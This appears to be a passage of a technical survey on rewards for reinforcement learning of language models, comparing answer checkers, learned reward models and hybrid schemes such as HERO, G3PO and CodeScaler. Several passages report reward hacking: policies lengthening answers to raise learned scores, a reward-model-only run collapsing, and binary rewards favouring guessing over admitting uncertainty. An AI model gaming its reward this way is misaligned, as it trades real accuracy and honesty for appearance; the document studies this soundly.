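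A simple right-or-wrong reward also favors guessing over saying "I don't know", because a correct guess earns one, while a wrong guess and "I don't know" both earn zero. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. But a Qwen model went from 1,136 unanswered questions to 102 after fine-tuning on written reasoning, without reinforcement learning, so checkers aren't the only possible cause.

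Labels from a checker don't reflect anything the checker fails to test. To teach a reward model to recognize clear explanations or valid methods, developers need pairs in which a person or a capable model has compared two correct answers, or pairs like those in Step-DPO that isolate a faulty step. A reward model trained on such pairs could be useful even alongside a perfect answer checker.

Formal proof checkers can close part of this gap. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs whose core program checks every logical step, so it can also check some results that have no reference answer. JURY-RL, a 2026 method that Gupta and Joshi describe, takes the policy's most common answer to a problem and uses a Lean proof to confirm it. One policy trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for a policy trained with the true answers.

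Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. JURY-RL translates ordinary answers into formal statements automatically, and 15.5% of the answers that passed its proof check were wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 possible defects in five Lean benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. A valid proof can also be very hard to read.

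### Repairing the checker

When a checker produces false negatives, improving it may be easier than using a reward model. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, switching from math_reward to math_verify in the same library recovered 225 right answers and removed the one false positive. Making a checker ignore a trailing period also takes almost no effort.

For harder cases, developers can use a small language model to recheck the answers that the rules reject. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to do this. It added about 6% overhead to training and raised the average accuracy of two policies by 2.6 and 2.8 points.

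Most of that gain came from a benchmark built around hard-to-check answers, where accuracy rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points, but Xu and colleagues graded those with the rule-based checker, so some improvement may have gone unnoticed. The rule-based checker had also made mistakes on the training questions, which gave TinyV more to correct than it would have in most datasets.

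Huang and colleagues tried the same approach with a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that they hadn't trained to check answers. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. Training for longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap, so false negatives can limit the accuracy a model reaches as well as delay learning. The gain was larger, at 3.6 points, on general science questions, where the rules had missed more right answers.

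*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify and makes little difference for competition problems with numerical answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model-based checker was far more accurate than the Math-Verify library but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Better tests have helped with code as well. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, had a language model write nearly correct programs, then generated tests that would expose their bugs. Each test also had to work with the reference solution. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition problems with these tests scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.4% when trained with the original CodeContests+ tests. Giving partial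 credit for passing some of the tests raised the score to 68.4%.

In Zhang's experiment with small models, by contrast, better tests had barely improved the policy. The experiment on competition problems used harder problems and a much larger model, and either could explain the difference.

None of these repairs needed comparison pairs. TinyV was trained on single answers labeled right or wrong, each shown with the reference answer. It checks only the answers that the rules reject. A reward model used in its place would have to judge those answers without the reference. But TinyV can't check answers to a problem that has no reference answer.

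## Scoring the same answer with a checker and a reward model

Even an accurate checker gives two right answers, or two wrong ones, the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. A reward model can give those answers different scores, but it sometimes scores a wrong answer above a right one. Several teams have therefore scored each math answer with both a checker and a reward model. If such a hybrid reward works, a reward model that is good at math, and the data that made it good, are useful even where a checker is available.

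Adding the reward model's score to the checker's score didn't help on Tülu 3's grade-school math problems. Later methods use the checker's result to limit what the reward model's score can change.

### Four formulas

Let $v$ be 1 if the checker accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it, and let $s$ be the reward model's score. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$r = w\,v + (1-w)\,s$$

If $s$ always lies between 0 and 1, an accepted answer gets at least $w$ and a rejected one gets at most $1-w$. Any $w$ above 0.5 therefore keeps every accepted answer above every rejected one. With a lower $w$, a high learned score can outweigh the verdict. An ordinary reward model's scores have no fixed limits, so no $w$ below 1 guarantees this order.

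The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of math models from Alibaba, uses a formula that does guarantee it:

$$r = \sigma(0.5\,s) + v - 1$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, so accepted answers get rewards between 0 and 1 and rejected ones get rewards between −1 and 0. If two answers have the same learned score and the checker accepts only one, their rewards differ by exactly 1. The gap is smaller when the rejected answer has the higher learned score. For example, an accepted answer with a score of −6 gets a reward of 0.05, and a rejected one with a score of 6 gets −0.05.

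To train the Qwen reward model, its developers collected six solutions to each of about 618,000 problems, sorted the solutions by whether their final answers were correct, and dropped the problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites the resulting reward as an example of adding a learned score to a sparse right-or-wrong signal.

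HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues introduced, compares each answer only with the others that got the same verdict. With the same range $c$ for both verdicts, as in their experiments, the formula is

$$r = v + c\left(2\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} - 1\right)$$

$s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the answers with that verdict, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $c$ is 0.05, accepted answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05. HERO then multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight, which is higher when the reward model's scores for that prompt vary more than usual. In the listed experiment settings, the weight ranges from 0.4 to 3.

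Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, ignore the size of the scores altogether. They sort the answers by verdict, use the learned score to order answers with the same verdict, and turn each answer's rank $\rho$ in a group of $G$ directly into an advantage:

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho - 1)}{G - 1}$$

The best answer gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Answers with the same verdict and the same score each get the average of their ranks.

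### The same four answers under three methods

Suppose the policy writes two right answers and two wrong ones, and the reward model scores a wrong answer highest. The sum in this table weights the checker at 0.2, and HERO uses a range of 0.05.

| Answer | Learned score | Weighted sum | HERO | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| B, right | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 2 |
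| C, wrong | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.05 | −0.67 |
| D, wrong | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −2 |

The G3PO numbers are already advantages, while the other two columns are rewards, so training still subtracts the group's mean from them. With the sum, standard GRPO gives A an advantage of −0.34 and C an advantage of +0.65, so training makes A, a right answer, less likely and C, a wrong one, more likely. Any weight above about 0.39 would have put these four answers in the correct order.

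HERO and G3PO both rank A above C. With HERO, subtracting the mean of 0.5 leaves +0.45 for A and −0.45 for C, close to the +0.5 and −0.5 that the checker alone would give.

G3PO guarantees the order of the answers, but it doesn't guarantee that right answers become more likely and wrong ones less likely. The middle of the ranking always gets an advantage of zero, however many answers are right. If only one of eight answers is right, the three wrong answers with the highest learned scores get advantages of +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29, so training makes them more likely too. If seven are right, three of them get negative advantages. With HERO's range of 0.05 and groups of eight, neither can happen as long as the checker accepts some answers and rejects others.

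### If the checker was wrong about C

Now suppose C is right and the checker rejected it because of its format. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the weighted sum now does best because it gives C an advantage of +0.65, while the other two methods give it negative advantages. HERO gives C −0.45 after subtracting the mean, barely better than the −0.5 it would get from the checker alone. G3PO gives it −0.67, compared with −1 from GRPO with the checker alone.

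Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their method ranks every answer the checker rejects below every answer it accepts, even when the rejection is wrong. If the checker's and reward model's scores are added instead, a high reward model score can partly offset the checker's error.

Which method is safer depends on how often a rejected answer with a high score is right. Tao and colleagues measured error rates on hard-to-check problems. If the checker and the reward model made their errors independently, those rates imply that roughly 54% of the answers that verl's math_verify rejected but AceMath-7B-RM scored above 7 would be right, so accepting the checker's rejection would be wrong slightly more often than right. Accepting it is safer on ordinary training problems, where checkers miss fewer right answers.

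The learned score can help a wrongly rejected answer more when the checker rejected every answer in the group. With the checker alone, the policy would learn nothing from that group. With HERO or G3PO, the answer with the highest learned score gets a positive advantage, and if that answer is right, the policy learns from it. If all the answers are wrong, the policy learns to write the wrong answer that the reward model scored highest.

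### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues tested HERO on two small models, Qwen3-4B and OctoThinker-8B (a Llama model with extra training on math). They first trained each model on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems, with AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. The 2,000 problems were either all ones the checker could grade, all ones it apparently couldn't, or half of each.

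A checker can grade the answers to four of the tests. For the other two, a GPT model compared the policy's answers with the reference answers. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training problems | Reward | Qwen3-4B, checkable tests | Qwen3-4B, hard-to-check tests | OctoThinker, checkable tests | OctoThinker, hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48.2 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
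| Checkable | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| Checkable | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Checkable | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
| Hard to check | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| Mixed | Checker | 56.1 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 28.2 |
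| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 33.2 |

HERO has the best average in every comparison. Qwen3-4B, trained with HERO on checkable problems, averaged 62.0 on the checkable tests, compared with 58.3 with the checker alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone. More than half of the gain over the checker came from AMC, a set of competition problems. When OctoThinker was trained on the same problems, HERO's lead was smaller, at 2.5 points over the checker and 2.0 over the reward model.

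HERO's gains are less consistent on individual tests than in the averages. After training on checkable problems, OctoThinker scored 28.4 with HERO and 31.6 with the checker alone on HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check tests. HERO's gain in the hard-to-check average therefore comes entirely from the other test, which uses textbook questions. The scores on checkable tests are averaged over eight seeds, but these apparently apply to sampling answers, not to separate training runs, so the scores don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

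The results for Qwen3-4B also seem to contain an error. Training with the reward model alone gives the same scores on all four checkable tests whether the training problems are hard to check or mixed. One row is probably a copy of the other.

The problems labeled "hard to check" probably include many that are simply hard to solve. Tao and colleagues sorted the training problems by generating solutions and running the checker on them. Problems whose solutions failed went into the hard-to-check set, but a solution can fail because it is wrong.

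When training problems are hard to check, a better checker achieves much of HERO's improvement without a reward model. Tao and colleagues used a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether each answer matched the reference. After training on hard-to-check problems with this judge, Qwen3-4B scored 55.6 on the checkable tests, compared with 47.4 with the rule-based checker and 56.8 with HERO. So most of HERO's advantage over the rule-based checker was due to that checker's weakness. When the training problems were checkable, Qwen3-4B scored 58.1 with the judge, no better than with the rule-based checker, and HERO kept its lead of almost 4 points. The paper doesn't report a version of HERO that uses the judge's verdicts, which would show how much the reward model's score adds to a good checker.

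It is unclear how weak the rule-based checker was, because the paper calls it verl's math_verify in some places and the Math-Verify library in others. The library accepted far fewer right answers in the team's own test.

### Which parts of HERO matter

The next table shows the results when Tao and colleagues changed one part of HERO at a time. All runs trained Qwen3-4B on checkable problems. The last column covers only HardVerify-Math, so it doesn't match the hard-to-check averages above.

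| Version | Checkable tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| HERO with a range of 0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Learned score ranks only rejected answers | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Learned score ranks only accepted answers | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Learned score ranks neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Range of 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Range of 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| No prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |
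| Best of three weighted sums | 58.7 | 61.4 |

Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is because answers can be wrong in many ways, so there is more to learn from comparing them. Another possible reason is that math reward models mostly learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. That skill is useful in the rejected group, where a few answers are actually right. It is less useful in the accepted group, where nearly all the answers are right, because correctness pairs never compare two right answers.

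During training, Tao and colleagues measured the chance that the reward model scored an answer the checker marked right above one it marked wrong for the same problem. The median was 0.92, so the reward model usually agreed with the checker, although it was close to guessing for 13.7% of the groups of answers. But HERO uses the learned score only to rank answers with the same verdict, which this measurement doesn't test.

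The 72-billion-parameter reward model gained 0.8 points on the checkable tests and lost 1.8 on HardVerify-Math. A score near 72% on 250 problems, with one answer to each, has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so neither model is clearly better. If a more capable reward model doesn't help, adding more or better math pairs to its training might not either.

HERO's lead depends on the settings. Widening the range from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the score on checkable tests from 62.0 to 59.4, the same as without any ranking by the learned score. With mixed training problems, a range of 0.1 worked better than 0.05 (58.8 versus 56.4). Tao and colleagues report these comparisons on the same tests as the main results, so picking the best range for each kind of problem may make HERO look somewhat better than it would on new tests.

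The comparison may also slightly understate how well a weighted sum can work. The checker was given weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the highest weight produced the lowest score on the checkable tests, 55.9. This is surprising because a sum with 90% of its weight on the checker should behave much like the checker alone, which scored 58.3. The paper doesn't describe rescaling the reward model's scores for this test. If the sum used them unscaled, a 10-point difference between two answers would add 1.0 to the reward even at a weight of 0.1, more than the checker's 0.9.

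### G3PO against a well-chosen sum

For their math experiments, Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems, with eight answers per problem. The learned score came from a Qwen math process reward model. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that developers often turn such a model's step scores into one score for the whole answer by taking their minimum or product. For example, steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a minimum of 0.5 and a product of about 0.41.

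The averages below cover seven math benchmarks, from GSM8K to three years of AIME. The policy averaged 28.0 before training.

| How the advantage is calculated | Reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Checker | 37.4 |
| GRPO | Process reward model | 36.4 |
| GRPO | Sum, weight 0.2 on the checker | 36.0 |
| GRPO | Sum, weight 0.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | Sum, weight 0.8 | 39.5 |
| Ranks | Checker | 36.0 |
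| Ranks | Process reward model | 37.1 |
| Ranks (G3PO) | Checker first, then process reward model | 42.1 |

G3PO beat the checker by 4.7 points and the best sum by 2.6, and it did better than every sum on all seven benchmarks. These results come from a single training seed.

Pronesti and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from giving the checker strict priority, which is hard to accept given their own mathematics. They point out that if the learned score lies between 0 and 1, any sum with a checker weight above 0.5 ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The sum with a weight of 0.8 therefore ranks the answers in the same order as G3PO, yet it scored 2.6 points lower. If that gap is more than chance, it must come from how the two methods turn the order into advantages.

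In the group of four from the worked example, a sum with a weight of 0.8 gives rewards of 0.86, 0.98, 0.19 and 0.02. The two right answers are close together, as are the two wrong ones, whereas G3PO spaces all four evenly. G3PO's advantages are also larger. For eight answers without ties, their average square is 1.71, compared with about 0.9 for GRPO. Since the learning rate was the same, some of G3PO's gain may have come from larger updates. But its updates were also steadier. GRPO's updates exceeded twice their median size on 7% of steps, and G3PO's never did.

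The weighted sums provide some evidence that ranking right answers above wrong ones matters. Average accuracy rose from 36.0 to 39.5 as the checker's weight increased from 0.2, which allows a wrong answer to outrank a right one, to 0.8, which does not.

G3PO also improved results outside math, with a different policy and a medical process reward model. On multiple-choice medical questions, it averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for GRPO with the checker alone. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, G3PO averaged 59.5% and GRPO 57.7%. Pronesti and colleagues tested the weighted sums only on math, so these results don't show whether a sum would have done as well.

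### When all the answers get the same verdict

If the checker accepts every answer to a problem or rejects every one, the learned score alone determines how the policy changes. For example, if four right answers have learned scores of 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, the differences are so small that they may mean nothing.

| Method | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Weighted sum with standard GRPO | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
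| HERO with a range of 0.05, before the prompt weight | +0.05, +0.02, −0.02, −0.05 |
| G3PO | +2, +0.67, −0.67, −2 |

G3PO gives these four right answers the same advantages it gave the earlier group of two right and two wrong answers. The last answer gets −2, the strongest possible penalty, for a learned score 0.03 below the best. Pronesti and colleagues mention that the reward model determines the advantages in such groups, but they don't test leaving them out.

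HERO enlarges small differences somewhat, because its formula always stretches the scores to fill the whole range, so a spread of 0.03 becomes 0.1. If training then divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, HERO's advantages would be the same as the weighted sum's, and the narrow range would offer no protection in these groups.

The HERO paper describes training with GRPO, which normally divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and doesn't mention changing this step. A reader on Hugging Face noticed that the division would cancel HERO's prompt weights, since multiplying every reward by the same number multiplies the standard deviation too. Tao and colleagues replied that they had removed the division and forgotten to say so. Without it, the reward model's score in a group whose answers all get the same verdict has only about a tenth of the influence that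 the verdict has in a mixed group. Adding HERO's formula to an ordinary GRPO program without removing the division would therefore produce a very different method.

The Qwen2.5-Math recipe divides by the standard deviation, but its developers trained the policy only on problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts. They sampled 32 answers to each problem. Even at a success rate of five in eight, 32 independent answers would almost never all be right, though this becomes more likely as the policy improves.

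Two experiments show why it is risky to rely on the learned score. Tao and colleagues trained a policy on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone. The average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. When they used the same reward model on checkable problems, accuracy did not collapse and settled at about 80%.

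Pronesti and colleagues tested the hybrid rewards by training for three times as long as usual.

| Method | Training length | Accuracy | Average learned score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | Normal | 76.4 | 0.65 | 410 |
| Unweighted sum | Tripled | 74.8 | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Normal | 78.1 | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Tripled | 77.6 | 0.77 | 740 |

With both methods, the policy learned to get higher scores from the reward model by writing longer answers, while its accuracy fell slightly. G3PO's accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, which could be chance, and its reward model score rose less, but its answers still became almost twice as long. The comparison has no run with the checker alone, so some of the extra length could have come from longer training itself.

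### A policy that improves with random rewards

G3PO's math results are harder to interpret because the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were right. In the version published in 2026, random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, and true rewards raised it by 29.1.

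In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert, who worked on the study, gives figures from an earlier version of it. Rewarding only wrong answers added 21.2 points, and rewarding any answer with a boxed result added 19.8. Other popular models, including Llama and OLMo 2, didn't improve like this.

In these runs, the policy seems to have used one of its existing methods more often. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while solving a problem, and its answers are more accurate when it does, even though it can't run the code. With spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from about 65% to more than 90%.

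Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. With random rewards, increases and decreases in probability should cancel out on average. Clipping cuts off more of the increases for rare tokens, so the policy drifts toward what it already tends to do.

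Researchers still disagree about this explanation, and Gupta and Joshi describe two others. The model may have seen the test problems in training, since it can complete 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Or the effect may depend on how strong the model is, because the bias from clipping looks too small to explain it and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the prompt matters. When both the training questions and the rewards were random, including the instruction "Solve the math problem" sharply changed the results.

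All of the methods in the G3PO comparison started from the same model, so a boost they all share can't explain why G3PO came out ahead. But the boost may not be equal. When all the answers get the same verdict, GRPO with the checker alone makes no reward-based update, while G3PO makes a full-sized one. If almost any update makes this particular model use its better habits more, G3PO could gain just from making more and larger updates. Running G3PO with random numbers in place of the learned scores would be a simple test of this, but the published ablations don't include one.

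Newer competition problems are a better test, because the gains from random rewards largely disappear on AIME 2025. G3PO scored 7.8% on that exam, compared with 5.5% for the checker alone, and 6.5% on AIME 2026, compared with 4.2%. But each exam has only 30 problems, so each 2.3-point gain amounts to about 0.7 more problems solved per attempt.

Another weakness of MATH500 as a test of these policies is that some MATH training problems are nearly identical to test problems, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. One training problem is to find the remainder when the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 is divided by 8, and the matching test problem is the same except that the divisor is 9. The Qwen developers removed such problems from their training data, but Pronesti and colleagues, who trained on MATH, don't mention doing so.

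The objection about random rewards applies less to HERO's results, because one of its two policies, OctoThinker, comes from outside the Qwen family and also improved. But Tao and colleagues don't report a run with random scores either, and their method also updates the policy on groups that a checker-only method skips.

### Specialized reward models and general ones

HERO, G3PO and Qwen2.5-Math all use reward models made for math. They show that math data can be useful for training a separate math reward model, which developers could use alongside a checker, but not that a general reward model would work in its place, with or without math pairs in its training mixture.

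Tülu 3 tested a general reward model on math, but only by adding its score to the checker's reward. Nobody seems to have used a general reward model in HERO or G3PO, although it would be easy to swap one in. Comparing two general reward models, one trained with math pairs and one without, would directly measure what those pairs contribute to a hybrid reward. None of these methods has been tried with unit tests, so this comparison is also missing for code.

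RewardAgent does combine a general reward model with checks, although it has none for math or code. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, started with ArmoRM and left its weights alone. A language model reads each prompt and decides which checks to run. For instructions such as a word limit, it writes a short Python program and runs it on the answer. For factual claims, it looks for differences between two answers, gathers evidence about them and gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. The total is

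$$r(x,y) = s(x,y) + \sum_{i} a_i(x,y)$$

where $s$ is ArmoRM's score and each $a_i$ is the result of one check. The general formula has a weight on every term, but the experiments set them all to 1. If two answers' ArmoRM scores differ by less than 1 and only one answer passes the factual check, that check decides between them.

With GPT-4o mini running the checks, RewardAgent raised accuracy from ArmoRM's 34.6% to 60.2% on the hard chat comparisons in RM-Bench, and from 51.9% to 68.2% on knowledge questions from JudgeBench. The checking procedure mattered more than the extra model. When GPT-4o mini scored each answer for factual accuracy without going through its steps, accuracy on the RM-Bench chat comparisons fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. A weaker model can't always carry out the checks. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini, the score on JudgeBench was only 52.9%.

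RewardAgent's better judgments also improved a policy. Peng and colleagues had ArmoRM and the Llama version of RewardAgent each choose the best and worst of eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, then used DPO to train the model on each set of pairs. The policy trained on RewardAgent's choices scored 58.2% on IFEval and 55.3% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, compared with 52.7% and 51.6% for the policy trained on ArmoRM's choices. So a general reward model can be useful alongside a check without first learning from comparison pairs to judge what the check already tests.

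For math, the learned score could likewise measure something that the checker doesn't. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to rate how concise a solution is. A wrong answer gets zero, however short it is, and a right one gets 1 plus a bonus for conciseness. The reward model therefore has no influence on a group of answers that are all wrong. The bonus shrinks as training goes on and is smaller for problems that the policy often gets wrong.

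Adding a conciseness reward model to the checker reportedly made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 8.1% more accurate on five benchmarks than using the checker alone, with 19.9% fewer tokens. Simpler rewards for short answers did much worse. With one of them, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 78.2% to 63.4% as the answers got shorter. The conciseness model was trained on about 66,000 single solutions rated by a larger Qwen model. It didn't need pairs of right and wrong answers because the checker already checked correctness.

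## Using reward models where no checker can run

Even a hybrid reward needs a reference answer or a set of tests for every problem, and most users' questions and many possible training problems have neither. Developers training a reward model need the checker only to make the correctness pairs. The model can then score answers to other problems, provided that what it learned carries over to them.

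The idea is older than RLVR. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and others at OpenAI, who created GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each as correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and trained a model to predict the label. The model then chose the best of 100 new solutions to each test problem without seeing the reference answer. With this selection, a 6-billion-parameter policy slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter policy. But accuracy started to fall when the model chose from more than about 400 solutions, because a larger sample was more likely to include a wrong solution that it scored highly.

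### Training a policy without running its programs

The fullest test of this idea for code is CodeScaler, a reward model that Zhu and colleagues made by further training a Skywork model on pairs of passing and failing programs. The pairs cover 24,000 problems from DeepCoder, a collection limited to problems with at least five tests and an official solution that passes them all.

A reward model that only reads a program may give a high score to plausible code that doesn't even parse. So Zhu and colleagues accept only responses with a single block of code and check its syntax, which doesn't require running it. Responses that fail get a reward of zero. But a valid program can have a negative score, which would put it below the broken ones, so they convert the score $s$ of every valid program to

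$$R = \ln(1 + e^{s})$$

which is always positive. A score of −2 becomes 0.13, and a score of 4 becomes 4.02.

They then trained two Qwen base models on three collections of problems, once with unit tests as the reward and once with CodeScaler. The table gives average accuracy on four programming benchmarks.

| Policy | Training problems | Before training | Unit tests | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
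| 8B | DeepCoder | 25.0 | 37.0 | 38.6 |
| 8B | KodCode | 25.0 | 33.5 | 35.3 |
| 8B | rStarCoder | 25.0 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| 14B | DeepCoder | 31.8 | 39.1 | 43.4 |
| 14B | KodCode | 31.8 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| 14B | rStarCoder | 31.8 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

CodeScaler did better than the tests in every row, but the DeepCoder rows overstate its lead because its training pairs were graded attempts at those same problems, written by a copy of the same 8B policy. On the other two collections, which give a fairer comparison, it led by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The scores average eight answers to each problem but apparently not repeated training runs, so the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance.

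Language models wrote the tests for KodCode and rStarCoder, and Zhu and colleagues show how such tests can fail. For rStarCoder, a model writes 16 solutions to a new problem, and the outputs that most of them agree on become the expected ones. Inputs that cause disagreement tend to drop out, and these are often the hardest. One problem, about arranging flowers, allows values of *n* from 3 to 30, but its tests stop at 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes every test, following about 33,000 branches when *n* is 9, but it would have to follow roughly $10^{17}$ when *n* is 30. A reward model trained on thorough tests might give this program a low score for being too slow, although the paper doesn't report CodeScaler's score for it.

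Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead mainly to its finer distinctions between programs, which tests can only pass or fail.

They also trained the 8B policy on DeepCoder plus 20,000 new problems that GPT-4o had written without tests. The policy averaged 39.6, up 14.6 points from before training. Training with CodeScaler on DeepCoder alone had already reached 38.6, so the new problems added only one point. When the original Skywork model supplied the reward for the same 44,000 problems, training collapsed and the policy's answers became extremely long. A longer run on DeepCoder with CodeScaler showed no sign of reward hacking, and accuracy and the learned score were both still rising after 650 steps.

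### AceCoder and programs that pass most of their tests

Earlier attempts to replace tests with a learned score had done worse. AceCoder (2025), the project behind the AceCodePair dataset, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model called AceCodeRM on programs that it graded with machine-written tests. Zhu and colleagues report that learned rewards did clearly worse than test-based ones in AceCoder's experiments. In their own runs on DeepCoder, the 8B policy averaged 33.2 with AceCodeRM and 37.0 with unit tests, while the 14B policy averaged 38.2 and 39.1.

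The comparison may somewhat understate AceCodeRM's performance, because the runs seem to have left out the syntax check and the score conversion. Together, these steps added 2.7 points when Zhu and colleagues applied them to the original Skywork model, and they might have closed much of the gap between AceCodeRM and the tests.

AceCoder also labeled its pairs less strictly, counting a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests and the rejected program did clearly worse. To test the effect of looser labels, Zhu and colleagues trained a version of CodeScaler that counted any program passing more than 70% of its tests as correct. The policy's average fell from 38.6 to 37.9, and the average for choosing the best of eight programs fell from 42.9 to 42.4. They attribute the drops to the looser rule teaching the reward model to favor some wrong programs, since a program can pass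 most tests and still contain a logical error.

The strict rule's advantage is less clear on the individual benchmarks. With the looser rule, the policy did better on the two sets of contest problems, CodeContests (35.0 against 33.9) and CodeForces (21.4 against 19.6). Its lower average comes almost entirely from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, where the score fell by 4.8 points. On hard problems a policy may rarely write a program that passes every test, so the looser rule could supply pairs where the strict one supplies none. Even the looser rule beat training with unit tests on average.

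### Choosing among eight programs

When best-of-N has no tests to run, a language model can write some. In CURE, a method that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, the policy writes eight tests for each problem and the system keeps the program that passes the most. With eight programs to choose from, CURE scored 43.6% on LiveCodeBench, CodeScaler 41.3% and the original Skywork model 37.7%. Choosing took 3.20 seconds per problem with CURE and 0.31 with CodeScaler. Neither figure includes the time to write the eight programs, so CodeScaler is less than ten times faster over the whole process.

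The next table compares reward models in three uses. The first results column shows the 8B policy's average after training on DeepCoder, and the second shows the best-of-8 average with a different policy.

| Reward model | Policy after training | Best-of-8 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 29.3 | 41.2 | 81.5 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 33.2 | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 35.4 | 38.2 | 78.8 |
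| CodeScaler, 4B | 37.2 | 39.8 | 82.9 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 38.6 | 42.9 or 44.2 | 84.1 |

Zhu and colleagues give two different best-of-8 averages for the largest CodeScaler model, but by either one, its lead over Skywork is far smaller than in reinforcement learning. The two smaller CodeScaler models choose programs less accurately than Skywork. The likely reason is that CodeScaler had two advantages in reinforcement learning that it lacked here: the syntax check, and a policy and problems represented in its training data. AceCodeRM scored 9 points below Skywork on RM-Bench, yet produced the better policy.

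Using any of these reward models to choose among eight programs solves more problems than a single attempt. On 239 CodeContests problems, a DeepSeek policy solved about 44 with a single attempt, 52 with Skywork choosing among eight, 57 with AceCodeRM and 60 with CodeScaler. For a Llama policy, the counts were 38, 47, 48 and 52. The two code-trained models, AceCodeRM and CodeScaler, beat Skywork by only one to eight problems.

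Even CodeScaler's scores often fail to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On programs from an 8B training run, correct programs averaged 10.9 and incorrect ones 3.8, and a correct program outscored an incorrect one 88% of the time. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the curves would overlap by about 39%. The overlap is probably larger for other programs, because these came from the same starting model and problems as the training pairs.

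### Judging a plan by the programs it leads to

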